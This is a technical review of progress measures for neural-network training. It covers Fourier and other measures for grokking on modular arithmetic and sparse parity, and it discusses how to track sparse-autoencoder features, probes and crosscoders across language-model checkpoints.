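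Multiplication also lacks a single logarithm when the modulus isn't prime. Modulo 15, multiplying by 3 sends both 4 and 14 to 12, so division can't recover the original number. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that multiplies modulo 165 (3 × 5 × 11). They sorted the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165. Within each class, multiplication is reversible, so each has its own Fourier basis. In the five largest classes, a subset of the available frequencies held over 94% of the embedding's squared strength. A researcher who applied one transform to all 165 numbers could easily miss this concentration.

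### Looking for waves in the weight updates

For addition, Xu studied the main directions of recent weight change, which Xu calls the "spectral edge". This small group of directions accounts for an unusually large part of the movement of the attention weights. Eigenvalues measure how much of the movement lies along each direction, and a large drop from one eigenvalue to the next marks where the group ends. In all 12 runs that grokked, the gap between the second and third eigenvalues later shrank by a factor of 15 to 110. This happened in only one of 24 control runs, which had no weight decay or used operations that didn't grok.

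This gap can be measured without a Fourier basis, but interpreting the directions requires one. For addition, Xu averaged the network's response over pairs with the same a + b. For multiplication, the corresponding quantity is log a + log b.

For multiplication in the usual order, no frequency held more than 11% of the variation in any of the three leading directions, about as much as noise alone would produce. In logarithm order, all three directions peaked at frequency 29, and the share for the first rose from 5.4% to 32%. As a control, Xu applied logarithm order to the addition network, where the peaks shrank to between a fifth and a third of their former size. The larger peaks for multiplication are therefore not an automatic effect of logarithm order.

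Subtraction gave a weaker result. Its leading directions peaked at three different frequencies, each accounting for about 16% of the variation, but so did directions outside the spectral edge. Xu reports this as a negative result, even though waves in a − b are a natural basis for the task.

None of the five bases that Xu tried for a² + b² gave a dominant frequency either. Addition and multiplication features together explained only 3% to 4% of the variance in the network's response, and including their products raised this to about 16%. Xu takes the increase as a sign that the network combines the two operations, since a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab. But the products also added about 11 percentage points for plain addition and multiplication, so the increase isn't specific to a² + b².

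The network may still use waves for a² + b² despite the flat result. Gromov's exact solution uses them, and Furuta and colleagues found a sparse neuron-logit map for this task. Furuta and colleagues examined the weights of finished networks, while Xu examined the effects of small changes to the attention weights, and a basis that suits one measurement may reveal nothing in the other.

Xu also tried methods that don't assume a Fourier basis. One of them, head attribution, measures how much of a direction lies in each attention head. The largest share was about 14%, compared with 12.5% if all eight heads had equal shares. However, Xu's definition divides the weights into 32 smaller blocks, for which an equal share would be about 3%. If the 14% is the share of one of those blocks, the directions are more localised than Xu concludes.

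In the sparse autoencoder mentioned earlier, the features most affected by two leading directions overlapped by 0.25 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random directions averaged 0.30 to 0.83. The effects of the leading directions spread over about 40 of the network's 128 activation dimensions. According to Xu, the structure lies in which input pairs a direction affects, and methods that look for particular heads or features would miss it.

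### Telling no progress from the wrong basis

A flat reading at an early checkpoint may mean that the network has learned nothing general, or that the measure uses the wrong basis. The easiest check is to apply the same measure to a finished network that generalises. If the reading is still flat, the measure uses the wrong basis or is applied to the wrong part of the network. A sharp reading shows that the measure can detect the final solution, but an earlier solution could have used other waves. This check can't be done if no run generalises.

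You can also test for progress without choosing a basis, by averaging the logits over all unseen pairs with the same right answer and calculating the loss from these averages. The test excludes training pairs because memorised answers would also lower the loss. With 30% of the pairs used for training at p = 113, about 78 unseen products share each answer, so errors that differ from pair to pair partly cancel. If this loss falls well below chance while the Fourier reading stays flat, the network has learned something general that the basis misses. If both stay flat, there is no sign of progress, although larger errors could still be hiding a weak general solution.

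Another order can be tested by comparing its spectrum with those of many random orders of the same numbers at the same checkpoint. Its spectrum should be much sparser. A network trained on a different operation is a useful second control, as in Xu's test of logarithm order on addition. If you searched through several orders to find a sparse one, you should test it on different runs from those you used to choose it.

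Even with a sparse spectrum, an ablation is needed to show that the network's answers depend on the logarithm waves, and Nguyen reports none. One could keep only those waves in the logits, and separately remove them, first in the finished network and then at earlier checkpoints.

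## Measures that do not need the final algorithm

Averaging the logits over pairs with the same right answer requires knowing the answers, but not the algorithm or a basis. Other measures can also track training without requiring you to work out the final network's algorithm. The knowledge they require ranges from a theory of the task to only the current weights, and this affects what you can conclude when a measure changes.

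### Sparse parity

Barak and colleagues derived their measures from a theory of the task, sparse parity. Each input is a list of n signs, +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the signs at k fixed positions, which the network has to find from examples. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. The product over any wrong set agrees with the label exactly half the time, even if two of its three positions are right.

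Many kinds of small network learned the task, usually after a long stretch with an error of about 50%. Training did not appear to be a random search, because a random search would sometimes succeed at once, and none of a million runs of one setup succeeded near the start.

To see where the hidden progress comes from, take a single ReLU neuron with all its weights at 1 and a loss equal to minus its output times the label y. The gradient for weight i is

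gᵢ = −E[ y xᵢ · 1(x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ 0) ],

where E is the average over all inputs and the last factor is 1 if the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The label is a product of signs, and any sign multiplied by itself is 1. If position i is one of the k that matter, y xᵢ is therefore a product of k − 1 signs. Otherwise it is a product of k + 1. For inputs made of signs, such products play the role that sines and cosines play for numbers modulo P, so the gradient consists of Fourier coefficients. With these starting weights, the coefficients for k − 1 signs are larger than those for k + 1.

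With five signs and two relevant positions, for example, the gradient is −0.1875 at the relevant positions and 0.0625 at the other three. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the first step raises the two relevant weights and lowers the rest. Barak and colleagues call the difference in size a Fourier gap. The gap shrinks as the problem grows. With small batches, noise hides the gap in any single step, and the gap's effect adds up only over many steps.

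This suggests a simple progress measure, the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value:

ρ(t) = max |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|, with the maximum over all i.

A weight updated only by noise moves a distance that grows with the square root of the number of steps, while a steady push moves it in proportion to the number of steps. Barak and colleagues found that, while loss and accuracy were still flat, ρ clearly differed from what noise alone would produce. The loss improved only once the relevant weights had grown larger than all the others.

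Computing ρ requires the starting weights, but not the hidden positions or a finished network. You need the theory to interpret it. The main experiments used new examples at every step, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise. In a grokking run, the weights also move a long way during memorisation, so a large ρ would not show that a general solution was growing.

A measure can predict success without tracking any feature. Barak and colleagues give the example of a program that tries every possible set in a fixed order. Its step count predicts how long it has left, even though it learns nothing until it reaches the right set.

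### The size of the weights

Computing the weight norm requires no knowledge of the task. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the norm fell throughout circuit formation, long before test loss did.

The norm gave less warning in other runs. In Lin and Wang's parity-matching runs, it stayed within about 4% of its value when the network first fitted the training data throughout the plateau. *ILDR* (2026), which looks for early signs of grokking, notes that the norm typically shifts at or after the transition.

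Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, showed that a network can grok while its norm rises. The network had three layers, each 200 neurons wide, and learned to classify handwritten digits from 1,000 images in the MNIST dataset. Golechha started it with weights eight times the usual size, a known way to produce grokking on this task. Normally the norm falls as such a network generalises. Golechha then added a reward for large weights to the loss L:

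L′ = L − δ Σ w², with δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The network still grokked, and its norm kept growing.

The reward is small, but it can still affect the weights because AdamW divides each gradient by its recent size plus a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸. Once the gradient of the ordinary loss has almost vanished, the reward makes each weight grow by about 0.004% per step, while weight decay at Golechha's setting shrinks it by 0.001%.

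A falling norm is therefore not necessary for grokking. Golechha draws the stronger conclusion that the norm doesn't cause grokking. But Golechha found the value of δ by manual search, and one successful setting can't show that shrinking weights have no effect in other networks.

You can also measure how similar the embeddings of different numbers are. Weight decay on its own shrinks every embedding by the same factor, which reduces the distances between them but leaves the angles unchanged. Embeddings can therefore move closer together without the network learning anything. If they were all identical, the later layers couldn't distinguish any two numbers. Whether a network groks also depends on which pairs it trains on, which the embeddings alone don't show.

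### Sparsity, entropy and sensitivity

Golechha proposes three other measures for ordinary classification tasks. **Activation sparsity** is the share of activations in a layer that fall below a threshold τ:

S = (1/(Dn)) Σ 1(aᵢⱼ < τ), with the sum over all D training examples and n neurons.

A rise in sparsity means that fewer neurons are active on a typical input. In the MNIST runs, sparsity levelled off just before the network began to grok. This plateau is an early sign of grokking, but a weak one for forecasting, because it takes time to confirm.

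**Absolute weight entropy** adds up a function of the size of each weight in a layer:

H = −Σ |w| ln |w|.

It stayed flat during overfitting and fell sharply as test accuracy rose. Golechha takes the fall as a sign that the weights are becoming concentrated on a few important connections.

However, the formula doesn't measure concentration reliably, because the sizes of the weights don't add up to 1 as probabilities do. For a 200 × 200 layer whose weights are spread evenly between −0.57 and 0.57, it gives an entropy of about 12,100. Halving every weight lowers the entropy to about 10,000, and doubling every weight lowers it to about 8,400, though neither change makes the layer more concentrated. Golechha's plots cover roughly the same range of values, so changes in overall scale could explain much of the fall in entropy, both when the norm shrank and when it grew. Dividing each |w| by the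 sum of all the |w| before applying the formula would remove this problem.

**Approximate local circuit complexity** measures how much a network's output changes when you set a random 10% of the weights to zero. If P(y|x) is the original probability of class y for input x, and P′(y|x) is the probability afterwards, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ P(y|x) ln [ P(y|x)/P′(y|x) ], with the sum over all inputs and classes.

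A low value means that the answers hardly depend on the weights you removed. Golechha associates low values with generalisation but does not say how long before generalisation they appear. As evidence for the link, Golechha reports that the same kind of network generalised without the delay when trained with dropout, which also disables random parts of the computation.

### Separating the representation from the readout

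Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, split a network at its last linear layer:

f(x) = W φ(x).

The encoder φ turns an input into a list of numbers, its representation, and the readout W turns the representation into logits. A network could fail on unseen inputs because its representations are poor, or because the readout doesn't make good use of them. Three of their measures help to separate these possibilities:

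- **Critical dimension** is the smallest number of dimensions to which you can randomly project the representations and still separate the classes with flat boundaries at least half the time. For modular addition, the classes are the 113 possible answers. A lower value means that the classes are easier to separate.
- **Linear probe accuracy** comes from training a new linear readout on the current representations. If it is well above the network's own accuracy, the network's readout is wasting useful information.
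- **Kernel alignment** compares two tables. One lists the inner products φ(x)·φ(x′) between the representations of all pairs of inputs, and the other shows which inputs share a label. High alignment means that training the readout quickly leads to the right labels.

All three require labelled examples, but no knowledge of why the labels are right.

Chou and colleagues applied the measures to modular addition, permutations of five objects and sparse parity, with three seeds for each combination of task and network. Critical dimension fell gradually. The share of the total fall that came before test accuracy began to rise ranged from about 20% to 80% on training inputs and from about 5% to 50% on unseen inputs.

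The figures for unseen inputs are better evidence of early general learning, because memorisation can also make the training classes easier to separate. At the lower end of that range, almost all the improvement came after test accuracy had started to rise. The figures also include the time before the network had fitted its training data, so they overstate how much improvement happened on the plateau.

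Kernel alignment was higher on training inputs than on unseen ones for most of the plateau. In the permutation example, the difference peaked around the time training accuracy reached 100% and shrank to zero as grokking finished. The difference was much smaller in comparison networks that generalised without a delay. Chou and colleagues conclude that the readout adapts to the training data before the representations are good enough for the network to generalise.

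They also question the MNIST setup that Golechha used. In their version, probe accuracy fell and critical dimension rose before test accuracy improved, so the representations were getting worse. Both the delay and this deterioration disappeared when they used ordinary starting weights and more training images. They call the delayed improvement spurious because it came from a poorly adjusted readout of worsening representations. If they are right, a measure that tracks grokking on MNIST may be tracking a different process from grokking in modular addition.

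### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. Imagine the region around the current weights in which the loss rises by less than ε, and then halve ε. The coefficient λ describes how much the volume of this region shrinks:

λ = −log₂ [ volume(ε/2) / volume(ε) ], as ε approaches zero.

If the loss rises like w² in one direction, the region is 2√ε wide. Halving ε divides the width by √2, which gives λ = 1/2. Each further such direction adds another 1/2. A direction where the loss rises only like w⁴ adds 1/4, and one where it doesn't rise at all adds nothing. A low coefficient therefore means that many changes to the weights hardly affect the loss.

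Nobody can calculate these volumes directly for a network with thousands of weights. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore use an estimate:

λ̂ = nβ [ average loss at nearby weights − loss at the current weights ].

They find the nearby weights w by taking gradient steps with added noise, so that w appears with a probability proportional to

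exp( −nβ · loss(w) − (γ/2) · (squared distance from the current weights) ).

Here n is the number of examples, β sets how strongly a high loss counts against w, and γ keeps the samples close to the starting point.

The refined version restricts this calculation to particular weights or data. Moving only one attention head's weights gives the coefficient for that head, and measuring the loss on computer code shows how much the head matters for code.

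Wang, Hoogland and colleagues applied it to a two-layer, attention-only transformer that predicts text. The coefficient curves for different attention heads looked similar early in training but later separated. Grouping the curves by shape gave the same groups as a separate analysis of what the heads do. In the second layer, heads that had memorised many common word sequences ended with higher coefficients than heads that followed a simple rule, such as matching brackets.

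The same was true of the two induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Their final coefficients were nearly identical on ordinary text, but one was clearly higher on code. Removing that head most harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which supports the difference the coefficients indicated.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues didn't study a grokking task or test the curves against a delayed jump in accuracy. The estimate also assumes that the current weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. They can't verify the absolute values in transformers, but they are more confident in the estimates' ranking of the heads.

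### Detecting a change and identifying it

The measures differ most in what they require and in how specific a conclusion they allow:

| Measure | Needed beforehand | What a change can mean | Timing relative to test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight movement | starting weights | some weights are getting a steady push | before, in sparse parity |
| Weight norm | nothing | the weights are growing or shrinking overall | before in the main run, elsewhere often with it or after it |
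| Activation sparsity | a threshold | fewer or more neurons are active | levels off just before |
| Absolute weight entropy | nothing | the weights have changed in scale or spread | with it |
| Local circuit complexity | inputs | the output depends more or less on a random tenth of the weights | no lead time reported |
| Critical dimension | labelled inputs | the classes are easier or harder to separate | partly before |
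| Local learning coefficient | data and sampling settings | the loss is more or less sensitive to the weights | not tested on grokking |
| Restricted loss | final frequencies | those frequencies favour the right answers more or less | before, in modular addition |

A general measure can show during a run that something is changing, but not what. The weight norm could fall because a Fourier circuit is replacing memorised answers, or just because weight decay is removing unused starting weights. The learning coefficient separated the attention heads by type, but naming the types required a separate analysis. Restricted loss is much more specific, but it can only be computed once the finished network's key frequencies are known.

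You can use both kinds of measure on the same run. A general measure takes little computation to track during training, and you could save checkpoints more often when it changes. Once training ends and you know the network's frequencies, you can compute restricted and excluded loss at those checkpoints to see what was changing.

### Comparisons on the same runs

Lin and Wang compared several measures on the four parity-matching runs in which restricted loss led test loss by only about 50 epochs. In this task, restricted loss can be defined without looking at the final model, because the correct rule is a single checkerboard pattern over the 48 × 48 table of inputs. Its short lead therefore can't come from choosing the wrong frequencies.

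Measures in the style of Barak and colleagues did no better. Lin and Wang found that the overall distance of the weights from their starting point levelled off early in training, though this measure could hide steady movement in a few weights. They also found that the checkerboard pattern in the last hidden layer stayed close to zero during the plateau and grew only around the time the network generalised.

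Their temporary changes in weight decay gave a much longer lead. The shifts in generalisation time began to track the size of the change about 4,000 epochs before the unmodified network reached 90% test accuracy.

But you can measure the shift only after the modified network has generalised. In one example, Lin and Wang trained 3,310 modified copies of a single run to measure it fully. They found that the network's response to weight decay had changed early, but nobody could have used this as a warning at the time.

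*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compares spectral entropy, a general measure, with alignment to the Fourier solution. Spectral entropy describes how evenly a matrix spreads its strength over independent directions. If pᵢ is the share in direction i, a common form is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, divided by the logarithm of the number of directions so that it lies between 0 and 1. In five runs, entropy fell from about 0.80 to 0.55 while alignment rose from about 0.11 to 0.65.

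The slowest run took 2.9 times as many steps as the fastest, but all five followed nearly the same curve of entropy against Fourier alignment. In these runs, entropy therefore tracked a network's progress about as well as Fourier alignment did, but it couldn't show which frequencies the network was using.

### Predicting in advance

Mehendale and Chopra also tried to use Fourier concentration as an alarm, though it rose even in transformers that never generalised. The alarm went off when concentration rose three standard deviations above its values in an early baseline period. In their network without attention, it went off as soon as that period ended, however long they made it. It also went off in all five networks they trained on random labels, where there was no general rule to learn.

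*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* proposes an entropy threshold and a formula for predicting when grokking will occur. The threshold varied by less than 3% between seeds, so a short pilot run could set it for a new task. You could then forecast grokking without using the end of the run, but you would still need the outcome of another run on the same task.

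The paper also recommends stopping training within 1,000 steps after the entropy crosses the threshold, and claims that this does not reduce final accuracy. If so, the network has finished generalising by then, and the crossing gives at most about 1,000 steps of warning.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* gives a rule that a researcher could apply during training. Its signal, a measure of the shape of the loss around the current weights, must rise to more than ten times its early value and exceed 20. The minimum of 20 prevents false alarms when the early value is close to zero. The paper applies the rule to two tasks that don't involve modular arithmetic: translating commands into actions and processing nested brackets.

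*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) aims for a stricter standard, with a separate forecast for each run, a range of likely times and a false-alarm rate. It criticises earlier work on spectral indicators for reporting none of these. One of its own spectral indicators looked promising but failed when retested.

Forecasting each run separately matters because grokking runs with identical settings differ greatly in timing. Methods that predict the time of a change from the training settings alone, such as the batch size, miss these differences because their prediction is the same for every random seed.

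### What larger models would need

Nanda and colleagues analyzed their network by hand, and their measures apply only to small networks on one task. They write that researchers would probably need to automate the analysis and find progress measures that don't depend on the task to study larger models this way.

There has been more progress on the second. Chou and colleagues can compute critical dimension for any classifier with a linear last layer, and the refined learning coefficient works on any part of a network. Neither measure replaces the analysis Nanda and colleagues did by hand. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues hope their method will eventually make head-by-head analysis unnecessary, but they still had to examine individual heads to find out what the groups meant.

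Chou and colleagues came a little closer to distinguishing algorithms without reverse-engineering the networks. Transformers and networks without attention grokked the same tasks, but as they learned, the class centres became less alike in the transformers and more alike in the networks without attention. This suggests that the two kinds of network reach separable representations in different ways, but it doesn't show what either computes.

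## Fixed features applied to language-model checkpoints

Part of the modular-addition procedure carries over to language models, because you can still choose features, hold them fixed and measure them at every saved checkpoint. But a language model has no addition table from which to derive a basis, and nobody knows the algorithm behind most of what it does. The features therefore have to come from the model's own activations, which changes what a rising or falling curve can mean.

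### A dictionary instead of a basis

The usual tool for finding such features is a sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation x, which is a list of D numbers from inside the model, and rebuilds it from a few entries in a learned dictionary of directions:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)
x̂ = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, with the sum over all features i.

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is on this input. Training adjusts the directions and the other weights to minimise the average of

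|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises high activity, which keeps most features at zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k most active features. Researchers then interpret each feature by reading the text that activates it most.

Unlike the Fourier basis, a learned dictionary does not reconstruct activations exactly. It usually has many more directions than the activation has dimensions, so it could in principle reconstruct any activation, but it is allowed to use only a few directions at a time, which leaves an error. No symmetry determines its directions either. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, point out that training a dictionary twice on the same activations can produce different features.

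A dictionary trained only on the final checkpoint would probably fit earlier checkpoints worse, whatever the model had learned by then. Some of the measured progress would therefore be automatic, as it would be with the singular vectors of the final neuron-logit map.

### Hidden directions can move

A more basic difference is that the Fourier measures describe how weights or logits vary with the numbers a, b and c, which mean the same thing at every checkpoint, whereas a dictionary fixes directions in the hidden space. Rotating all the 128-value embeddings in the same way would leave the size of every Fourier coefficient unchanged. But nothing in training keeps a hidden direction in place, because the later layers can adjust when it moves.

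Suppose a feature has strength 1 and its direction turns by an angle θ. Measuring along the old direction now gives cos θ, so a turn of 60 degrees halves the reading although the feature's strength is unchanged. If we also ignore readings below 0.5, a slightly larger turn makes the feature seem to disappear. The ten hidden directions that Nanda and colleagues removed from the finished addition network would have had this weakness if applied to earlier checkpoints. Their restricted and excluded losses avoid it because they work on the logits.

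Xu and colleagues measured how far such directions move in Pythia-410m, an open language model with 410 million parameters and 154 public checkpoints between steps 0 and 143,000. Their method, SAE-Track, trains a dictionary on the untrained model, uses it as the starting point for the dictionary at the next checkpoint, and so on. Feature 100 at one checkpoint therefore starts training from feature 100 at the previous one. In their worked example, the first dictionary took 300 million tokens to train and each later one took 5 or 15 million.

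They compared each direction with its own final version, using the cosine

cos = dᵢ(t)·dᵢ(final) / ( |dᵢ(t)| |dᵢ(final)| ).

Early in training, the cosines varied widely and many were low, but they then rose quickly and levelled off close to 1. Many feature directions kept moving after the text that activated the feature had settled on one meaning. A dictionary fixed at the end of training would therefore give low readings at earlier checkpoints for some features that already had their final meaning.

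As with the distance to the final weights, the end of the curve is guaranteed, and even a direction that moved at random would get closer to its final position over time. The evidence comes from when the cosines rise and how many directions are still moving late in training, but both depend partly on the dictionaries. Training a dictionary only briefly could leave a direction near its predecessor when the model's own feature had moved further. Extra training could also shift a direction when the model had not changed. Continuing to train a dictionary on one unchanged checkpoint would show how much movement comes from the method, but Xu and colleagues report no such control.

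Running the procedure backwards, from the final dictionary to the first checkpoint, produced the same overall pattern. This makes it unlikely that the early dictionaries had used up the available features before more complex ones could form. But each dictionary in the backward run also starts from its neighbour, and this inheritance may still make the curves smoother than the real changes.

Xu and colleagues' theoretical argument for inheritance is weak when checkpoints are as far apart as they are in practice. They prove that one training step moves an activation by at most ηLG, where η is the learning rate, G bounds the gradient and L bounds how sensitive the activation is to the weights. After step 1,000, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound between neighbouring checkpoints is 1,000 times as large. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that widely spaced checkpoints make features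 harder to follow.

### Fixing the examples

Xu and colleagues also built a progress measure that fixes a set of inputs rather than a direction. For each feature, they took the 25 or so pieces of text that activated it most at the final checkpoint. They ran the same text through every earlier checkpoint and calculated

Mᵢ(t) = average similarity within this set − average similarity within a random set,

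where similarity is the cosine between two activations. Rotating the whole hidden space leaves these cosines unchanged, so the measure is much less sensitive to moving directions than a fixed dictionary is.

Features that respond to a single token, such as "century", scored high even before training because activations for the same token were already similar. Those early scores therefore aren't evidence that the model had learned anything. Features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, started lower and mostly rose gradually.

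Choosing the examples at the end of training creates the same selection problem as choosing the final key frequencies. The plot would leave out any group of examples that belonged together halfway through training but later separated. Selecting examples at several checkpoints, and following each set forwards and backwards, would reveal such groups.

At the first checkpoint, the feature for the word "firm" was active on both "issued a firm threat" and "landscape design firm", but by the end its strongest examples all used the business meaning. Those final examples all contain the same word, so if you track the feature only on them, it may look almost complete from the beginning. You would miss that the model still had to learn to narrow the feature's meaning.

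The random baseline can also mislead. Early in one small GPT-2 model's training, nearly all activations pointed the same way, so even random examples had a similarity close to 1. The progress measure dropped to almost zero for every feature because the baseline had risen. Plotting the two averages separately makes this easy to spot.

### One dictionary for the whole run

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, by contrast, kept one dictionary fixed. They studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model already trained to follow instructions, during 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The training rewarded an answer only if it was correct and appeared inside a required marker.

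Their dictionary doesn't come from any single checkpoint. They pooled activations from the base model and all the later checkpoints, 13 in total, and trained one sparse autoencoder on the pool. It has 12,288 features for activations of 1,536 numbers and uses 32 features at a time. They then froze it and applied it to each checkpoint. They define the drift of feature i as

Δᵢ = (average activity at the last checkpoint) − (average activity in the base model).

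Pooling reduces the bias towards the end of the run, because the dictionary has to describe the base model too. But pooling still requires every checkpoint, so nobody could have used this dictionary during the run. The drift formula also misses a feature that rises and then returns to its starting level, although plotting the feature's average activity at all 13 checkpoints would show the rise.

The share of activation variance that the dictionary failed to reconstruct rose only slightly during training, from 0.521 to 0.539. A large rise would have suggested that the dictionary fitted the base model much better than the trained one. The number of active features stayed at 32 throughout, but this adds little evidence because the autoencoder keeps 32 active by design.

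The reconstruction error is nearly constant across checkpoints, but the dictionary leaves out more than half the variance at every one. A change confined to that part would not appear in any feature. In the addition network, you could look for such a change at the other frequencies, but there is no comparable list of what a sparse dictionary leaves out.

The features that grew most were active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the symbols that mark mathematical formulas. Those that shrank were more often active on the people, objects and units in a problem. Du and colleagues conclude that a short run of reinforcement learning mainly changed how the model laid out its answers. They describe the change as gradual, but report that about 86% of the total growth happened within the first 50 steps. They saved checkpoints 50 steps apart, so the plot can't show whether this early growth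 was smooth.

The size of the drift is uncertain too. In one comparison, the largest drift in layer 27, near the model's output, is 0.060, but in another a single feature drifts by 0.47. Du and colleagues don't explain the difference. The direction of the changes is better supported, because the main features moved the same way in three training runs with different data or algorithms.

Du and colleagues tested whether the growing features mattered by adding their directions to the activations of the base model:

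| | Correct, with the required marker | Correct, in any format | Marker present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base model with the directions added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The confidence intervals are wide, but the effect on the marker is large, and random directions did not produce the same peak. The directions changed the base model's behaviour much as reinforcement learning had, so these fixed features probably played a similar role at the start and the end of the run.

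When Du and colleagues removed a set of arithmetic features from the trained model, its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 35.8% to 24.2%. But holding these features at a chosen level in the base model raised accuracy by only 6 percentage points, while reinforcement learning raised it by about 34. The features stayed active while the trained model wrote its answer but faded in the base model. So even if the final model depends on a direction, that direction may not be enough to produce the behaviour earlier in training.

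The features also depend on the choice of autoencoder. Du and colleagues trained several types of sparse autoencoder on the same activations, and the directions that grew most had a cosine of only about 0.30 between types, compared with 0.05 for random directions. Researchers who analyse the same addition network will agree on what frequency 14 is, but two researchers using different autoencoders may agree that formatting features grew without having a single feature in common.

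### When a reading falls but the content remains

A linear probe, which predicts some property of the input from an activation, is a simpler fixed reader. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained probes on models that were still learning and then left the probes unchanged. The probes' accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps of model training in all three random seeds.

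You could easily take this for forgetting. But Dingeto then ran the same inputs through the old and new versions of the model and used about 7,000 pairs of activations to fit an affine map, which is a matrix A plus a constant shift s:

old activation ≈ A × (new activation) + s.

Fitting the map required no labels. When Dingeto passed the new activations through such a map, the old probes regained their original performance in all nine cases, which appear to be the three later checkpoints and six pairs of models trained from different seeds.

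The algebra shows what this recovery means. If the old probe calculates w·h + c from an activation h, then on mapped activations it calculates

w·(Ah + s) + c = (Aᵀw)·h + (w·s + c).

This is another linear probe on the new activations, with direction Aᵀw instead of w. The information was still linearly decodable, but the original probe used the wrong direction.

The movement was more than a rotation. In the three cases Dingeto examined in detail, the best rotation recovered only about half the lost accuracy. Restoring nearly all of it required stretching or mixing the activations along 16 to 64 dimensions. Dingeto seems to have run these tests on small transformers trained on synthetic stories, but cites concurrent work that found the same drift and repair in language models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

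Content can also become harder for any linear probe to read. In a separate experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with an extra objective that kept certain words easy to read from its activations, then continued training without that objective. This time Dingeto trained new probes at every checkpoint. Their scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.98 to 0.83 within 250 steps and to 0.79 after 2,000. Scores for a comparison model trained without the extra objective stayed at about 0.77. The fall can't be explained by the words being encoded along different directions, because the new probes would have found those directions.

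Together the two experiments suggest a way to interpret a fixed probe that stops working:

| What happened to the content | Old probe | Old probe after realignment | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stayed in the same direction | works | works | works |
| It moved to another direction | fails | works | works |
| It is no longer linearly readable | fails | fails | fails |

The same reasoning applies when a dictionary of the final model's features is used on earlier checkpoints. If a feature is inactive at an early checkpoint, the model may not have learned it yet, or may have learned it in a different direction. Fitting an affine map from the early activations to the final ones could distinguish these possibilities, if you test the map on held-out inputs.

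At very early checkpoints, an affine map might recover a final feature using only information about the current token, which even an untrained model's activations carry. A map fitted to an untrained model therefore gives a baseline, and only recovery beyond that baseline would suggest learning. As with any decoder, successful recovery doesn't show that the model uses the information.

### Crosscoders

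A crosscoder is the main alternative to choosing between a fixed dictionary and a moving one. Du and colleagues mention it as a way to compare different models, and it can also compare checkpoints of the same model. It gives every feature a single activity on each piece of text but a separate direction at each checkpoint:

fᵢ = ReLU( Σ wᵢ(t)·x(t) + bᵢ ), with the sum over all checkpoints t
x̂(t) = b₀(t) + Σ fᵢ dᵢ(t), with the sum over all features i.

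Here x(t) is the activation at checkpoint t for the same text. If a feature's direction changes between checkpoints, dᵢ(t) can change with it, so the change no longer looks like the feature disappearing. The length of dᵢ(t) indicates how strongly the feature appears at checkpoint t and is near zero where the feature is absent.

A crosscoder solves the problem of feature directions that change between checkpoints by assuming that each feature is active on the same inputs throughout training. The "firm" feature breaks this assumption, since it was first active on every use of the word and later only on uses that mean a company. A crosscoder would probably represent it as two features, one shrinking and one growing. That may be fair, but you would have to notice that the two are related.

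Hindsight also remains a problem because the activity fᵢ combines activations from all checkpoints, so the final model can determine when a feature counts as active. If the early model's activations are merely correlated with that activity, dᵢ(t) can have a noticeable length before the early model has a feature of its own. A useful control would be to train a crosscoder on only the early checkpoints and look for the same feature.

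A crosscoder grows with the number of checkpoints it covers. At the size Du and colleagues used, a single dictionary's directions contain about 19 million numbers, and those of a crosscoder for 13 checkpoints would contain about 245 million. You would also have to retrain or extend the crosscoder to add a new checkpoint, whereas you can apply a fixed dictionary to one immediately.

### When are two features the same?

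All these methods need a criterion for whether a feature at step 5,000 is the same as one at step 100,000. A fixed dictionary requires the two to have the same direction, SAE-Track requires a chain of small changes connecting them, and a crosscoder requires them to be active on the same inputs. These criteria can disagree. The formed features in SAE-Track kept their meaning while their directions turned, and a direction could also come to represent something else without moving.

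Barez and colleagues warn that explaining a feature's direction in a trained model does not show that the mechanism worked the same way earlier in training, or that it works that way in another run. They recommend retesting the explanation at neighbouring checkpoints and with other random seeds. They also note that no study has shown that the quantitative findings about grokking transfer directly to large language model training.

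Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly against relying on the finished model. They see a model as a snapshot of a process, so research on a single checkpoint can describe what the model computes without explaining why training produced it. In their view, researchers would show real understanding by predicting a property before a run ends, changing course during the run and eventually designing training that reliably gives the desired result.

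They have evidence that a model's training history contains information its final checkpoint lacks. In work they cite, intermediate checkpoints were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what a model would finally memorise. Other work found that the overall loss curve was smooth, but separating the loss by type of example revealed sudden improvements in individual skills.

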